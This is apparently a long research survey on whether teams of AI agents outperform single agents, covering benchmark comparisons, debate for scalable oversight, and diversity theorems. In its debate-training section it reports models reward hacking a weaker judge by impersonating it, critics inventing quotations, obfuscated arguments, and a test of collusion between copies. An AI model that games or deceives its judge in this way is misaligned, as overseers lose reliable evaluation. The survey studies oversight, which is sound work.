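These failures make it harder to apply results from agent teams to the dispute about superintelligence. The agents in these experiments still failed many tasks, and some held exactly the information that their teammates lacked. The results therefore don't show that one mind is enough, as they would if capable agents gained nothing from a team because they had no errors left for others to correct. Better cooperation could raise the level of skill at which teams stop helping, even if each agent worked no better alone.

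## Why do leading laboratories still run many copies of their best models at once?

Teams of capable agents did worse than one agent in many controlled experiments, most of which used models from 2025 or early 2026. Yet the leading laboratories sell products that run many copies of their best models on one task. Their published scores suggest that many copies are usually somewhat more accurate than one and finish long jobs sooner.

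### Parallel work in current products

Google's version is Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models. Google says that Gemini generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before answering (quoted in Willison, 2025). An advanced version reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (Google DeepMind, 2025). The version for everyday use was faster but reached only bronze level on the same problems.

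It is hard to tell how much parallel thinking adds, because Google compares Deep Think with other models and not with the same model without it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for the February 2026 version on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think for complex science and engineering* reports 48.4% for Deep Think and 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro is an older model, and CodingFleet, a software vendor, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44.4% on the same exam. If Deep Think runs on that model, about 7 of the 11 points come from the better model and at most 4 from parallel thinking.

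OpenAI calls its most expensive mode Pro. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra Pro as available on some paid plans but gives scores only for ordinary Astra. Scores for both versions of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, are available on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the open web. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4%, and CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 90.1%, which would mean that Pro removed 37% of the errors. Pro modes may also let each attempt reason for longer, so parallel work might explain only part of the improvement.

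Anthropic lets its Claude models start copies of themselves, called subagents, and give them parts of a job. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the company says Claude Opus 5 has become better at doing this without instructions. VentureBeat describes "dynamic workflows", a feature of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for which Anthropic's example is a migration across hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The program's existing tests determine whether the result is good enough.

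### Scores with and without a team

Anthropic has also published the most direct comparisons, in the system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) that accompany its releases. For several models in a row, it ran BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with one agent and with teams of agents running the same model. It began with Claude Opus 4.6 and soon repeated the test with Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. It later tested Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted partners, and then Opus 5. R&D World gives the figures for Opus 4.8.

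| Model, in order of release | One agent | Best team | Absolute gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 82.1% | 8.1 points | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 points | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 points | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 points | 33% |

The team did better every time, although all five models scored far above the 45% at which Kim and colleagues expected teams to stop helping. With this many questions, chance could easily shift a gain by two or three points, so only the gain for Opus 4.6 is in much doubt.

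Whether the gain shrinks as models improve is less clear. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 make the fairest comparison because their teams had the same design, in which an orchestrator with no search tools delegated all the research to subagents. Sonnet, the weaker model, gained five points more than Opus, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and its error rate also fell by a larger proportion. On DeepSearchQA, which requires an agent to compile complete lists of answers, the team added 1.9 points for Sonnet and between 1.2 and 1.4 for Opus, a difference too small to mean much.

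The later models don't continue that decline. Mythos 5 was more accurate alone than Opus 4.6 and still gained nearly twice as many points, but Anthropic had improved the teams by then. In the design that scored 93.3%, the lead agent could search for itself, and its subagents stayed active, remembered what they had found and could message one another. These improvements may have offset a decline in how much a team helps more capable models. Five pairs from one company on one test are too few to establish a trend, particularly when the team design changed between them. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in a pre-release configuration, and it advises using those scores only to compare one agent with a team.

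The series may not go much further, since single models now score about 90% on BrowseComp. For Fable 5.1, the newest model with published team results, Anthropic tested teams only on a programming benchmark.

In the table, a team of copies of one model does about as well as a somewhat stronger model does alone. Sonnet 4.6's team scored 82.1%, and Opus 4.6 alone scored 83.7%. Opus 4.8's team scored 88.5%, and Mythos 5 alone scored 88.0%. This may be why laboratories run many copies of their best models. A customer using Sonnet can switch to a stronger model, but a laboratory already using its best model cannot, so running more copies is one of the few ways left to get a better answer today.

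### Whether extra computation explains the gain

The teams used more tokens, and a single agent also does better with a higher token limit. Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 64.7% on BrowseComp with a limit of one million tokens, 69.7% with three million and 74.0% with ten million. If tripling the limit once more added another four points, a single agent would close about half of the gap with the team.

Anthropic's later tests come closer to a matched-compute comparison. Mythos 5 scored 4.2 points higher as a team of ten agents, each limited to one million tokens, than as a single agent limited to ten million. (The 5.3-point gain in the table came from a team that could start any number of subagents.) Opus 5's best score also came from ten agents limited to one million tokens each.

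A single agent and a team with the same token limit may still use different numbers of tokens. Anthropic found that a single Opus 4.6 agent leaves part of its limit unused on most questions, and that with Mythos 5, token use rises with the number of agents. Part of a team's advantage may therefore be that it keeps searching after a single agent would have stopped and answered.

On ProgramBench, the programming benchmark, by contrast, five copies of Mythos 5 with a million tokens each scored 7.9 points higher than one copy with a million tokens. The model receives a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Its score is the share of hidden tests the new program passes.

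But Anthropic also let a single Mythos 5 work on these tasks for up to five sessions in a row, again with a million tokens per session. Its score rose from 84% with one session to 93% with five, a gain of about nine points, which is at least as much as five agents working together added. On this benchmark, extra computation seems to account for all of the team's gain in accuracy.

### Finishing sooner

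On ProgramBench, the five agents were faster than one agent, which is useful even when a team is no more accurate. They reached a score of 60% in less than a third of the time. With Opus 5 the team was 2.2 times as fast as one agent, and with Fable 5.1 it was twice as fast. The lower figure for Fable 5.1 may not reflect a real decline, because Anthropic changed how it estimates time, and the estimate for that model counts the time that agents spend waiting for each other. On BrowseComp the speed advantage grew, with ten agents 2.7 times as fast as one for Mythos 5 and 5.9 times as fast for Opus 5.

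The averages depend heavily on the slowest questions. Anthropic sorted the BrowseComp questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly. On questions those models got right at least half the time, a team of ten Mythos 5 agents typically took longer than one agent, because coordinating the agents took more time than dividing the work saved. On the harder questions, the team was typically 1.6 times as fast, and the total time fell by a factor of 4.4.

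The design of the team also affects speed and token use. In one design, the orchestrator waits for every subagent to report before continuing, so the slowest one holds up the rest. Teams whose members carried on independently reached any given accuracy sooner and with fewer tokens. Anthropic thinks they used fewer tokens because their agents kept what they had learned, whereas the waiting orchestrator started a new subagent for each subtask and had to brief it from scratch.

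### Turning more attempts into more right answers

Accuracy can also keep rising with the number of copies if something can recognise a right answer, which a vote can't do. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one attempt is right is then about 40% with ten attempts and 99% with ninety. If the model also gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, ninety attempts will produce that answer about 27 times and a right answer only four or five times. The vote will almost certainly be wrong, but a program that can test each answer will find a right one.

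Brown, Juravsky and colleagues showed in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) how large this effect can be. An open model trying to repair faults in real software fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt, and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. On maths problems, the share solved at least once also kept rising with thousands of attempts. But when the researchers chose an answer by vote or with a trained grader, accuracy levelled off after a few hundred attempts, because neither method could reliably pick out the rare right answers.

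Checkers differ in how often they accept a wrong answer. Unit tests run code and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss any fault that they don't trigger. A proof assistant, which checks every step of a formal proof, almost never accepts an invalid one, though someone still has to check that it proves the right statement. A trained grader is itself a model and can make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

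Even a small rate of false acceptance matters when right answers are rare. If each attempt is right with probability p, and a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, then the first answer it accepts is right with probability

p / [p + (1 − p)f]

| Chance of success per attempt, p | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 34% |
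| 50% | 99% | 91% |

More attempts make an imperfect checker more likely to accept one, but they don't make the accepted answer more reliable. With a stronger model, the answers that the same checker accepts are more reliable because fewer of the attempts are wrong. The checker also helps less, because a single attempt is more often enough.

How much stronger models gain from coverage depends on why they still fail. OpenAI tested two generations of its models on SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does from its compiled file. Anthropic gave two of its models five attempts each at WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites.

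| Test | Model | One attempt | At least one success | Absolute gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, four attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 12.8 points | 29% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 11.2 points | 93% |
| WebArena, five attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.3% | 73.0% | 7.7 points | 22% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 points | 19% |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had a 55.9% chance of success on every SRE-Bench task, four attempts would have solved about 96% of the tasks. They solved only 68.7%, so the model mostly failed the same tasks each time. Astra, the newer model, by contrast, solved nearly all the tasks it first failed within three more attempts. It gained almost as many percentage points from the extra attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and far more as a share of its failures.

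On WebArena the newer model gained slightly less on both measures. Both models kept failing about a quarter of the tasks, either because the tasks were too hard for them or because the tasks or the grading had faults. Two pairs of models can't show which pattern is more common. Coverage is also only an upper limit on what a user would get, because it counts a success even if nobody could have identified it among the failures.

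In web research, as in programming, an answer can be easier to check than to find. Finding an obscure fact may take hundreds of searches, but once one agent has found the right page, the others can usually confirm it quickly. This may be why teams of agents still help on BrowseComp when voting adds little on multiple-choice tests. In customer service, an agent can't easily test whether it has understood what a customer wants, and teams did badly there in Yang and Shi's experiments.

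Laboratories also use parallel work when no outside checker is available. For the 2024 olympiad, Google DeepMind's systems worked in formal languages such as Lean, which let a computer check proofs. Experts had to translate the problems first, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025, Deep Think wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. A proof assistant can't check such proofs directly, so the model had to judge and choose among its own lines of reasoning. Google's *Model Evaluation* likewise scores Gemini 3 Deep Think on one final answer per question, so the model gets no credit for a correct idea it dropped along the way.

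In medical diagnosis, too, nobody can check the answer immediately. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another questions the cost of each proposed test. On 304 difficult published cases, OpenAI's o3 was right 78.6% of the time alone and about 80% as a panel. A more expensive version that combined the conclusions of several panels reached 85.5%, with about a third fewer errors than o3 made alone.

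Across the models that Nori and colleagues tested, the panel raised diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points on average. The gain was smaller for o3, the strongest model, which fits the view that better models benefit less from a panel. But the o3 panel that scored 80% was about as accurate as o3 alone and spent about 70% less on medical tests, so the panel's main benefit for o3 was lower cost.

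## Does debate before a weaker judge become more useful as the debaters improve?

Debate can also help an outside judge. In one design, two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides which is right. The aim is scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

When equally capable models debate each other, a second model is useful because the first may be wrong. A weaker judge needs the second model because it can't tell whether the first is wrong, which gets harder as the first becomes more skilful. The advantage of two debaters over one therefore need not shrink as the debaters improve. In experiments, it has grown when judges depend on the debaters for evidence and when models train against a fixed judge. When judges can see everything the debaters see, better debaters have made little difference, and some judges have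 been too weak to benefit at all.

### A game that liars should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models through a zero-sum game. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie.

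Counting prime numbers shows how this could work. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes up to about a million, and the judge can't count them. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to her total. At least one of them is therefore false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks a false count. After twenty rounds only one number is left, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

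Irving and colleagues show that, if both agents play perfectly, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. In a small experiment, agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Few practical questions divide so neatly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win.

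### Judges who cannot read the source

Early trials in which people debated for only one or two turns didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a benefit with skilled human debaters who could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the model debaters stronger. Each question had two possible answers and was about a science-fiction story that only the debaters could read. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story. For comparison, judges also questioned a single "consultant", a model that had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

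| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' skill by having models write several arguments at each turn and use the one that another model rated most persuasive. They ranked 20 debaters in a tournament and then had each one debate a copy of itself. The judge's verdicts were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a consultant arguing alone was more persuasive. The advantage of debate over a single consultant therefore grew as the models became more skilled at persuasion.

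More persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth here because debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. When human judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the honest debater had picked poor quotations, which a better debater would do less often. But the judges could follow the arguments and lacked only the text, and debaters could not pass off invented quotations as real. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also suggests that solid evidence matters, since people in its trial tended to judge debates more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small.

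### Judges who see the same question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B.

The benefit mostly disappeared on five text tasks, including maths, science and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Compared with answering alone, Gemma 7B did worse after reading a debate, GPT-3.5 did slightly better and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse when it judged copies of itself. Stronger debaters made verdicts slightly more accurate on the tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, but hardly changed accuracy on the other tasks.

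Debate still had an advantage over a single consultant. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges noticed wrong answers much more often in a debate than with a consultant, though they also rejected right answers more often.

More recent experiments help explain these mixed results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a strong model solve a problem and defend its answer. A copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, the set of abstract puzzles. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts, on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers:

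| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
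| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge doesn't predict the gain. It was about nine points for both the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, yet only the Qwen judge benefited (by 7.3 points with a simpler prompt). The gain depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims. Without a critic, the gpt-oss-20B judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. That fell to between 16% and 31% with a critic, when it otherwise tended to summarise the debaters' claims.

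In the three successful pairs, a single critique helped as much as multiple rounds did. For the larger Qwen pair, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

These results partly answer the objection that two copies of one model will share their mistakes. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they only had to check an answer, so a copy can catch some errors that the model makes when it solves problems. Other errors survive. When the critics were wrong, it was usually because they had endorsed a wrong answer. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, mainly because judges accepted plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

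### Judges who fall too far behind

The three successful pairs were also the most capable. In a later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that a judge needs a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate. If so, improving the debaters without improving the judge won't always help.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the debaters the same and varied the judge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it. The accuracy of the smallest judge, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The changes for the other four large models could be due to chance.

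People did better than the small models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, whereas it was about 50% after hearing from a single consultant. They started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held a false belief about the topic. With about 90 people in the debate group, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final score is compatible with guessing. Another human trial, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate beat a single adviser by 10% overall. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics. Neither result shows whether stronger debaters would have helped people more.

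*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is stronger than its overseer. It measures the gap in Elo points, which are used to rank chess players. With a 400-point gap, the stronger player would normally win about ten games in eleven. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% of the time in three other games, and all four rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still. Verdicts therefore become less reliable as the gap widens, but the second debater doesn't necessarily become less useful, since a single strong adviser might mislead the judge even more often.

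Debaters' persuasive skill could also grow faster than the judge's ability to resist it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth was less of an advantage for language models than for human persuaders, and suggests that this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive. Those models had no opponent. A debate would give the other side the same skill, but that helps only if the side arguing for the truth can use it at least as well. Khan and colleagues found that it could, but Kenton and colleagues (2024) saw no clear sign of this on tasks without an article hidden from the judge.

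### Arguments too long to check

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw is so well hidden that the opponent can only guess where it is. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with a hundred difficult steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but he has only a 1% chance of picking the faulty step. Better debaters don't necessarily solve this, because Alice can also construct harder arguments.

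*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then chooses one of these claims and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim.

In the example, Bob could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is only about 37%, so Bob can doubt the conclusion without finding the flaw. To win, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong, which is hard if she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

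An honest Alice has a similar problem because small doubts about a hundred true steps also add up. She needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change when Bob's probabilities are slightly off. Without stability the method becomes less useful, but an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument. These are theoretical guarantees, and the experiments described here used simpler forms of debate.

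*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two models instead cooperate openly to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check. The paper reports that this works better than ordinary debate, particularly when the judge is much weaker than the models.

### Training against a fixed judge

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train models, but most of these experiments only prompted existing ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear success with training, which raised the judge's accuracy by about four percentage points on questions about stories the judge couldn't read.

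Kenton, Janzer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what happens as debaters improve in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, Flash-Lite, accepted its solutions. The trained model began slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. In one setup the judge saw only the solution, while in the other the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

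Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to recognise right answers stayed about the same, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak.

That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. The critic's advantage was small at the peak and grew as training continued, because the solver without a critic became more misleading. The critic also mattered more when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Letting the solver reply to the critic improved results further with this weaker judge, but not with the ordinary one.

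The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, whether or not the solution was right. Even with the limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

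Two copies of one model might also cooperate against the judge. The scoring discourages this, since one side's gain is the other's loss. To test this, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. During training, the solver learned to ignore its instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge accepted them. The test was mild, because an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to train away than a habit of cooperating that the models learned themselves.

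## Which advantages of a group would survive if every member reasoned very well?

Every model in these experiments still makes mistakes, so the results don't directly show what a group would add to a model that reasons almost perfectly. An indirect approach is to ask where a group's advantage comes from and whether better reasoning would remove it.

A group can correct its members' random slips, which is why a majority of Condorcet's voters outperforms a single voter, but this advantage disappears if nobody slips. Voting can still help when members are wrong because their evidence is misleading. Suppose three perfect reasoners each see a different clue, and each clue independently points to the right one of two answers 70% of the time. Each reasoner alone is right 70% of the time, and their majority is right 78% of the time. Three careless voters with the same individual accuracy would do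 equally well, but better reasoning would not improve the results of the three perfect reasoners, since their errors come from the clues.

### Searching for better solutions

A group can also find solutions that none of its members would have found alone. The best-known argument that variety can matter more than skill in such a search comes from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which Hong and Page published in 2004. Their simulation places 2,000 possible solutions around a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12. An agent with the list 1, 4, 11 looks one place ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries four places ahead, then eleven, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. Members of a group take turns, each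 continuing from where the last one got stuck.

Groups of ten random agents reached an average value of 94.5, compared with 92.6 for groups of the ten best agents. The random agents were only slightly worse than the best ones when working alone, since individual scores ranged from 84.3 to 87.3 in a typical run. The best agents tended to use the same step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

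Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which makes four main assumptions:

- An agent never moves to a worse solution.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever a search gets stuck short of the best solution, some agent in the population can improve on it.
- One type of agent has the highest average score.

According to the theorem, if agents are drawn at random from this population, with repeats allowed, then for some group size a random group will do better than an equally large group made up of the best agents from a much larger draw. This is because a big enough random group contains every type of agent, so it always reaches the best solution. The much larger draw contains enough copies of the single best agent to fill the selected group, and these copies all get stuck in the same places.

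Hong and Page's theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best solution, so it can't show that such an agent would need a group. No group could do better than such an agent. Hong and Page write that their assumption "simply necessitates the group setting".

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. If the whole population always succeeds and the best agent sometimes fails, the population obviously does better than copies of the best agent. She also points out that an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the theorem is no guide to hiring. AI developers, however, can run fifty copies of one model, and the leading laboratories often run many, so comparing copies with a mixed group is realistic for them. But random sampling makes copies of a language model less alike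 than copies of an agent in the theorem.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which can be fixed by adding an assumption about ties. She doubted that diversity explained the simulation and credited randomness instead, because groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than typical random groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reply that the score is a poor measure of diversity. It compares two lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different. Groups chosen to cover as many step sizes as possible did beat random ones. They also repeated the original simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 sets of random values.

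But the result depends on the kind of problem. In the original simulation, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, so the agents that do best on one set of values have no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues tried values that change gradually around the circle. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, and once the changes were gradual enough, groups of the best agents did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when agents could have a wider range of step sizes.

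Other critics are more sceptical. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability matters far more than diversity under realistic assumptions. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when.

Thompson notes that an agent could solve the problem in the simulation by checking all 2,000 points. That works only for small problems. A design with 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10^90 versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a superintelligence couldn't check them all, so it might still need several approaches to a hard problem.

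A single mind could use all of those approaches, though. An agent with all twelve step sizes would stop only where every agent in Hong and Page's simulation would be stuck, so it could search as thoroughly as the whole population. Forethought's imagined superreflector, who has AI build the best case for every value system, relies on the same idea.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) nevertheless expect breakthroughs to come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than from a single superintelligence. They argue that uniform groups settle on an answer too early. In the 1950s, an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of stomach ulcers, and research on the idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued and eventually found decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause. Singer and Garzino Demo also think that a single investigator can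 rarely be both cautious and bold.

An ideal reasoner could avoid both problems by spending part of its effort on ideas it considered unlikely, as research funders do. A real AI might stop doing this once it had formed a strong opinion, so the argument is stronger for very capable but imperfect minds than for perfect ones.

### What messages can add

Members of a group can also learn from each other's messages. Let Y be the right answer, X the evidence that every agent has, and M a message that one agent writes after studying X. The agent may make random choices as it writes, as language models do, but these have nothing to do with Y. By Bayes' rule, someone who knows X and then reads M should give a possible answer y the probability

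P(y | X, M) = P(y | X) × P(M | X, y) / P(M | X)

The writer knows nothing about the answer y beyond X. Given X, the message M is therefore equally likely whichever answer is right, so P(M | X, y) equals P(M | X). These two terms cancel in Bayes' rule, and the reader's belief stays the same.

The data processing inequality is a more general form of this result. It uses mutual information, written I(Y; X), which is the average amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The information that the evidence and the message together give about the answer can be split up in two ways:

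I(Y; X, M) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; M | X) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; X | M)

The term I(Y; M | X) is zero because the message adds nothing for someone who already has the evidence, and I(Y; X | M) can't be negative. So I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X), which means a message can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence it came from. Longer debates don't change this, because every reply also derives from X.

The argument applies to an ideal reader, who has already drawn every conclusion that the evidence supports. An ideal reader who knew the axioms would learn nothing from a proof, though a human mathematician can learn a great deal from one. Real models are more like the mathematician. When agents with the same evidence help each other, they share conclusions that the others haven't worked out. The result implies that debate among such agents becomes useless as they approach perfect reasoning. Sajjadi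 Mohammadabadi, who proves a version of it for debates of any length, notes that it doesn't predict whether debate or voting will do better with the same amount of compute.

Agents with different evidence can tell even a perfect reasoner something new. In an example adapted from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, three agents each see a different toss of a fair coin and have to decide whether the total number of heads is odd. Seeing one or even two of the tosses gives no information about the answer, so a perfect reasoner who saw only one would be right half the time. Three agents who shared their tosses would always be right. Better reasoning wouldn't shrink this advantage, but a single reasoner who saw all three tosses would do as well as the group.

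### Testing agents with the same evidence

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) used the data processing inequality to predict that one agent would do at least as well as a team given the same evidence and amount of thinking. They tested four models on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts, for example to find the population of the town where a certain novelist was born. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens per question, which teams had to divide among their members.

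They tried five team designs. In one, a planner split the question into steps and agents solved them in order. In another, two agents answered, criticised each other's answers and left a third to decide. These are the average scores over the four models and two tests:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Step-by-step team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
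| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela found that the teams had a clear lead only at a limit of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At every higher limit, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

The strongest model Tran and Kiela tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a partial exception. On MuSiQue, the harder of the two tests, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the ordinary single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up. If stronger models gained less from debate, one would expect the opposite. But a single agent and a team could use different numbers of thinking tokens under the same limit. A single Gemini agent tended to stop well short of its limit, while teams wrote more because they made several calls. On the smaller Gemini 2.5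 Flash, the step-by-step team used about twice as many thinking tokens as one agent. When Tran and Kiela told the single Pro agent to compare several interpretations of the question before answering, debate's average lead fell from about 4 points to under 2.

Tran and Kiela also predicted that teams would do better when a single agent made poor use of its evidence. To test this, they damaged the text given to a Qwen model. The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the step-by-step team did better at 70%. When they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest damage. The team had no extra evidence in these tests. It apparently won at 70% by separating useful text from misleading text more reliably, which an ideal reader could have done alone.

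Flash's errors on MuSiQue show that teamwork can do little about missing knowledge. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent answered 389 correctly and the step-by-step team 337. Only one of them was right on 196 questions, so they made some different mistakes. But both were wrong on 714, and the right answer appeared anywhere in their thinking on only about 3% of those. The model probably lacked a fact it needed, and another copy would have lacked it too.

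### Testing agents with divided evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with four candidates, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to pool their facts, covers the case where agents have different evidence. He also tested votes among copies with partial evidence and, as on MMLU-Pro, debates with irrelevant messages:

| Method | Chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the facts | 92.5% |
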